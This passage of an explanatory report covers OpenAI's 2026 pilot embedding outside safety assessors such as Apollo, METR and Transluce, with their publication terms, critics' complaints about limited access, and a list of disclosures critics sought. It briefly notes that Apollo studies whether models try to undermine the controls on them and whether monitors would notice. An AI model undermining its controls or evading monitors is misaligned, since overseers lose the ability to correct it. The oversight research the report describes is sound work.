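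Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people are spending four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether monitors would notice. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the project's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

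METR is studying misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and sets its own priorities within the limits of its agreed access. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and to Mowshowitz this looks much like contract work.

These terms improve on some earlier ones. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that its post about GPT-5.6 Sol had to be reviewed and approved by OpenAI's communications and legal staff. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI also asked outside assessors to allow time for fixes before publishing their findings. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, but a long one could let a launch go ahead before the public hears of the problem.

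Critics said the pilot fell short of Altman's promise, and two of the assessors partly agreed. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a tester who is afraid of her managers is unlikely to call.

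OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but agreed that it did not fulfill the pledge.

By early December the scope of Apollo's assignment was in dispute. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

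The pilot will still produce a useful record, because Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Outsiders will then see how OpenAI handled a series of disagreements, which they cannot see for its release decisions. But without access to Slack or the ability to talk freely with staff, the assessors cannot compare what employees privately think of a model with what they say in a release meeting.

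### What critics asked OpenAI to disclose

OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general also require it to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, starting about a year after the October 2025 restructuring. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for the first one. Four of them bear directly on how OpenAI settles launch disputes:

- What counts as a "safety and security" decision. The board committee has approval rights only over these, so a narrow definition would leave it with little to approve.
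- When and how the committee has used its authority, including any part it played in the decisions before the Hugging Face break-in.
- What money, staff and technology the committee has, in specific numbers that outsiders can track from year to year.
- How and when OpenAI told the committee about safety incidents, and what the committee did in response.

The other four concern the directors and the nonprofit's control. The critics want to know how directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts between the two, and how OpenAI decides that a director is independent. They also ask whether the nonprofit would keep its powers after a stock market listing. Finally, they ask how OpenAI would carry out its old pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project came close to building highly advanced AI first.

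The list covers the board committee thoroughly but omits how often leaders rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice. OpenAI could publish that number without revealing anything about how its models work.
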